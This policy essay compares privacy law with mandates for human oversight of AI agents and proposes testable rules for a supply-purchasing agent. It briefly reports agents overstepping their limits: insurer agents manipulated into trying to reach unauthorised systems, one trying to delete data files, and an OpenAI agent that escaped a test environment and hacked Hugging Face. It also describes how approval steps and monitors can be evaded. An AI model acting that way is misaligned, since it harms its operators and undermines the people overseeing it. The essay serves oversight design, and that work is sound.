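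Eight of the 15 thought too few people were involved in AI systems' decisions, and ten worried about automating too much. Thirteen said people needed to be able to understand a model's decisions. Eight wanted human checks at particular points, and one compared this with flying, where pilots must take over once certain thresholds are reached.

The interviewees were less sure who should do the checking. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Some described departments that each thought another should handle AI compliance, because the paperwork distracted them from their main goals. Ten also said they had to take their suppliers' compliance on trust, and that they could not learn even from a site visit how well a supplier governed its systems. An employer that buys an agent without most of its safety information would likewise have to trust the supplier.

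Two interviewees wanted the law to require companies to appoint someone to oversee AI, much as the GDPR requires some companies to have a data protection officer. Others worried about the overseer's incentives and knowledge. One argued that a person who owns shares in the company can't choose impartially between profit and ethics. Two thought human overseers could introduce biases of their own.

McCormack and colleagues recruited their interviewees through their own professional networks and included no machine-learning engineers, so the counts don't represent the industry. The interviews are more useful as examples of what can go wrong inside a company that already relies on AI. One interviewee's employer had introduced AI in a hurry without teaching staff about the risks, so the people best placed to notice a problem did not know what to look for.

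## Which lessons from privacy carry over to agent oversight

Lessons from privacy apply to AI agents only where the two problems are alike. They have much in common, but some differences make oversight easier to require by law than privacy, and others make it harder.

### What the two problems share

An engineer told to make oversight "effective" has much the same problem as one told to take "appropriate" privacy measures, because neither word specifies what a tester should check. In both cases, the product team also bears the burden. Adding an approval step slows the agent and may delay the launch, while the benefit is that an accident doesn't happen.

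Both fields rely on reused components. According to Staufer and colleagues, nearly all of the 30 agents in their index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A company that builds a purchasing agent on one of these models can restrict what the agent does, but it can't redesign the model.

Review can also hold up a finished product in both fields. At three round tables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, participants said cautious risk departments could delay AI projects (Bank of England, 2026). Possible reasons included a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to demonstrate compliance thoroughly. When a department first sees an agent that is nearly finished, it is much easier to ask for more documents than for a different design.

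An inspector can see who oversees an agent in a minute, but may need days to find out whether that person ever overrules it. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, warned of this problem in June 2026. Its draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, contrasts meaningful oversight with oversight that is "nominal or driven by 'tick-the-box' compliance".

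In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise companies that use the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They point out that the GDPR may encourage this, because some of its protections apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". This gives a company a reason to add a person to the process, even if that person does very little. However, the UK regulator insists that the person's input be meaningful.

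### Where agents differ

A company can test an agent's stop button by pressing it, and can try to make the agent misbehave before deployment. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the FSB's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. No similar test can prove that a company has never used phone numbers it collected for security to advertise.

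Exercises have limits, though. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers can't list every failure in advance, because they build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions. Exercises can also be dangerous. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

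Customers often want control over an agent because they bear the consequences of its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and others of 86 systems in use, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. Few customers were as demanding about privacy. But customers who demand control over agents are mainly trying to prevent harm to themselves. An employer may never learn that its recruitment agent rejected a good candidate, and the candidate had no say in choosing the agent. Customers also want speed, which is one reason many Claude Code users switched off its approval prompts.

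The small number of model developers could help, because one company's improvement can reach many products, as Apple and Google's did in contact tracing. But with so few developers, many agents may also share a fault. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that agents responding in similar ways to the same trigger could make markets more volatile in a crisis (Seers, 2026).

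The largest difference is that oversight depends on a person's attention, whereas encryption protects a file whether or not anyone is watching. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were easy to miss. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden faults. They ran generic checks that didn't produce the evidence they needed, and some misread the evidence they had.

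A better interface may not solve this. One of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but the interface had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A provider could add such an interface in good faith and make its customers' overseers more confident without making them more accurate.

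An agent's behaviour can also change when its supplier updates the model. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to choose products from a mock online shop that showed eight items in two rows. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top row, and its purchases shifted substantially between products. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. Newer models may not have this bias, but a company would have to test each one to find out.

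### Five features of a mandate that could work

Privacy duties got lost at several points between the legal text and the running software, and each loss suggests a feature an oversight mandate should have.

An oversight mandate should require a function that someone can test. Most developers in the health app experiment failed when given only a general reminder, whereas AI coding tools did much better when given detailed guidelines. Nobody has run the same comparison with human developers, so the evidence is only suggestive.

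Someone also has to be able to block a release. Lawyers who had the power to refuse a tool got products changed, while designers without that power were often overruled. For an agent, this power would have to cover model updates as well as new products. The evidence comes mainly from interviews and from Facebook's 2020 order, which also introduced several other changes.

The running system should enforce the rule. Facebook's checks on individual routes to data missed some routes, and its later system, Policy Zones, attached restrictions to the data itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes a similar problem with agents. An instruction in an agent's prompt makes a forbidden action less likely but can't prevent it. Access permissions can, but they usually don't depend on what the agent has already done. An agent that is allowed to read the customer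 database and send emails has all the permissions it needs to leak the database.

Kaptein and colleagues propose a separate checker outside the agent. Before each action, it would calculate the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation. It could block an external email if the agent had already opened confidential records and allow the same email otherwise. The paper reports no experiments, and someone would still have to write the rules that the checker applies.

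Of the lessons from privacy, outside measurement has the best support. Researchers and regulators using different methods kept finding software whose behavior contradicted its maker's documents, such as apps that correctly stored a user's refusal but sent the advertising ID anyway. Measurement reveals such failures, but companies may need another reason to fix them.

The last feature is enforcement that comes before anyone is harmed. French websites added reject buttons after the regulator, without waiting for a leak, penalised Google and Meta for a design. Early enforcement matters even more for agents, because some of their actions cannot be undone. The timing in France is persuasive, but regulators have rarely acted before a product's launch, so there is little evidence on how well that works.

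| Feature | Evidence from privacy | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A function that someone can test | Suggestive | Suggestive: planted commands showed how rarely testers refused dangerous actions |
| An owner able to block release | Suggestive | Absent: nobody has compared companies with and without one |
| Enforcement in the running system | Suggestive | Suggestive: an automated reviewer blocked most planted commands in its maker's own test |
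| Outside measurement | Strong for finding failures | Suggestive: Anthropic strengthened its reviewer after Apollo Research measured what it missed |
| Consequences before harm | Suggestive | Absent: Article 14 does not apply yet |

Even the suggestive evidence on agents is limited. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most work on human oversight of AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

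### The case against detailed rules

Someone could accept all five features and still think that lawmakers should not specify them in detail. A law passed in 2025 might well have required an approval prompt before every command, because Claude Code worked that way. That requirement would then have hindered the use of the automated reviewer that caught far more of the planted commands a year later.

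A fixed legal quota for human review can be wrong even when the technology stays the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes READY, a way of measuring how much human oversight a system needs to be reliable. Two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. A quota of 30% would have been enough for the second system but too low for the first.

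Requiring a human decision can also make results worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. These losses occurred on decision tasks and where the AI alone outperformed the person. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster, but a rule that puts a person behind every decision doesn't distinguish cases where she could prevent one from cases where she only lowers accuracy.

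A company can obey a detailed rule and still defeat its purpose, and the clearest example is a requirement that a person approve every action an agent takes. A recruiter who has a second and a half for each application can approve every decision the agent makes, and her employer can then prove that a person approved them all. Kaptein and colleagues add that the violation may happen before the approval step, and that an attacker can lead an agent to that step through actions that each look harmless.

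Asking users for approval less often creates a different problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in the details of one command.

These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe a method, such as a prompt or a review quota. A rule that an agent must halt within five seconds lets engineers choose how to meet it, and better technology won't make it obsolete. But companies can game a required result. For example, a company that designs its own test of human attention can plant errors that are too obvious to miss.

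### Financial regulators prefer accountability

Financial regulators have had to face these problems early. More than half of finance firms already use agents, according to a survey that Breeden cited in June 2026. She told a central banking conference that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". She then called for "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks", as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. A month earlier, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) had reported that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop.

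TechInformed reported that, according to the FSB's June draft, an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps, and errors may enter at any of them before staff can intervene. The draft accepted that machines may have to do much of the monitoring, but said that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability".

The regulators still support human approval. Reuters reports that the final guidance, published in October, calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people. The guidance is voluntary, which makes it easier for the industry to endorse. In its response to the draft, the industry body GFMA (2026) had called the practices "well positioned" to help with new risks.

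Accountability has an advantage over detailed rules because lawmakers don't have to predict the technology. A manager who will answer for an agent's failures has a reason to find out how it behaves, and usually has the authority to delay its deployment. This is close to the authority view of privacy.

But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard argues that Britain's existing regime, which makes senior managers in finance personally responsible for their areas, does not fully address tools that increasingly make their own decisions. If nobody has defined what a working control looks like, it will be hard to decide whether a manager took reasonable care. Accountability also needs a supervisor who regularly examines the firm, and unlike banks, most companies that use agents don't have one.

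### Rewriting the duty for an agent that buys supplies

An agent that orders supplies for a chain of dental clinics is a simple example of how a duty to design for effective oversight could be made testable. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover this agent, since purchasing is not one of the high-risk areas. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Reversibility | The agent may search, compare prices and place orders that the clinics can cancel free of charge for 24 hours. A person must approve anything final, such as a non-refundable order or a payment to a new supplier. |
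| Spending | A person must approve any order above €500, and any order that would take the day's unapproved total above €2,000. The payment system enforces both limits. |
| Stopping | Within five seconds of a stop command, the agent places no more orders and lists those that someone can still cancel. |
| Attention | Twice a year, and after every change of model, an outside tester mixes 50 faulty approval requests with 500 sound ones. Reviewers must reject at least 40 of the faulty requests and no more than 25 of the sound ones. |

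The rule on reversibility would miss orders that become final because nobody looks at them. If the agent places an order on Friday evening, the 24 hours run out before the staff return on Monday. Telling them on Monday would be what *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls "notification rather than control". The rule also applies to each action separately. The agent could cancel a regular delivery of gloves, which is easy to reinstate, and still leave a clinic unable to treat patients the next morning.

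The spending rule needs a daily total because an agent could otherwise split a €900 purchase into two orders of €450. Even with that limit, the agent could spend €42,000 over 21 working days without asking anyone. Price is also a poor guide to harm, since a €40 box of latex gloves could injure a patient with an allergy.

The limits would also miss an agent that regularly buys the wrong product at an acceptable price. When Allouah and colleagues made one of several otherwise identical products slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. They also had an AI model rewrite sellers' product descriptions to appeal to AI buyers. This raised the products' average market share by 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying.

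The newest models tested almost never broke an explicit instruction to stay within a budget. Enforcement in the payment system therefore matters mainly when an agent malfunctions or someone manipulates it. The FSB's draft similarly suggested restricting agents' direct access to payment systems and requiring human approval for transactions above a certain value.

If the agent places an order every two seconds, the stopping rule allows at most three more orders after the command, worth up to €1,500 in total. But the five seconds start only when someone presses the button, and the rule doesn't ensure that anyone notices the problem. It also doesn't cover orders that the agent has already passed to another company's agent.

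The attention test has to be large enough that luck doesn't decide the result. Suppose the reviewers would catch 70% of errors in the long run, which is below the required 80%. With ten planted errors and a pass mark of eight, they would still pass about 38% of the time. With 50 errors and a pass mark of 40, they would pass about 8% of the time. The limit on wrongly rejected requests stops reviewers from passing by rejecting everything.

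A good score could still overstate how well the reviewers do on an ordinary day. One request in eleven is faulty in the test, but the real rate might be one in a thousand, and people who almost never see an error are likely to check less carefully. The tester can plant only the kinds of error she has thought of. The test also measures whether reviewers reject a bad order, not whether they then buy the right thing. It covers only the requests that reach them. The €40 box of gloves would never need approval, so the reviewers could pass every test without seeing the agent's most dangerous mistake.
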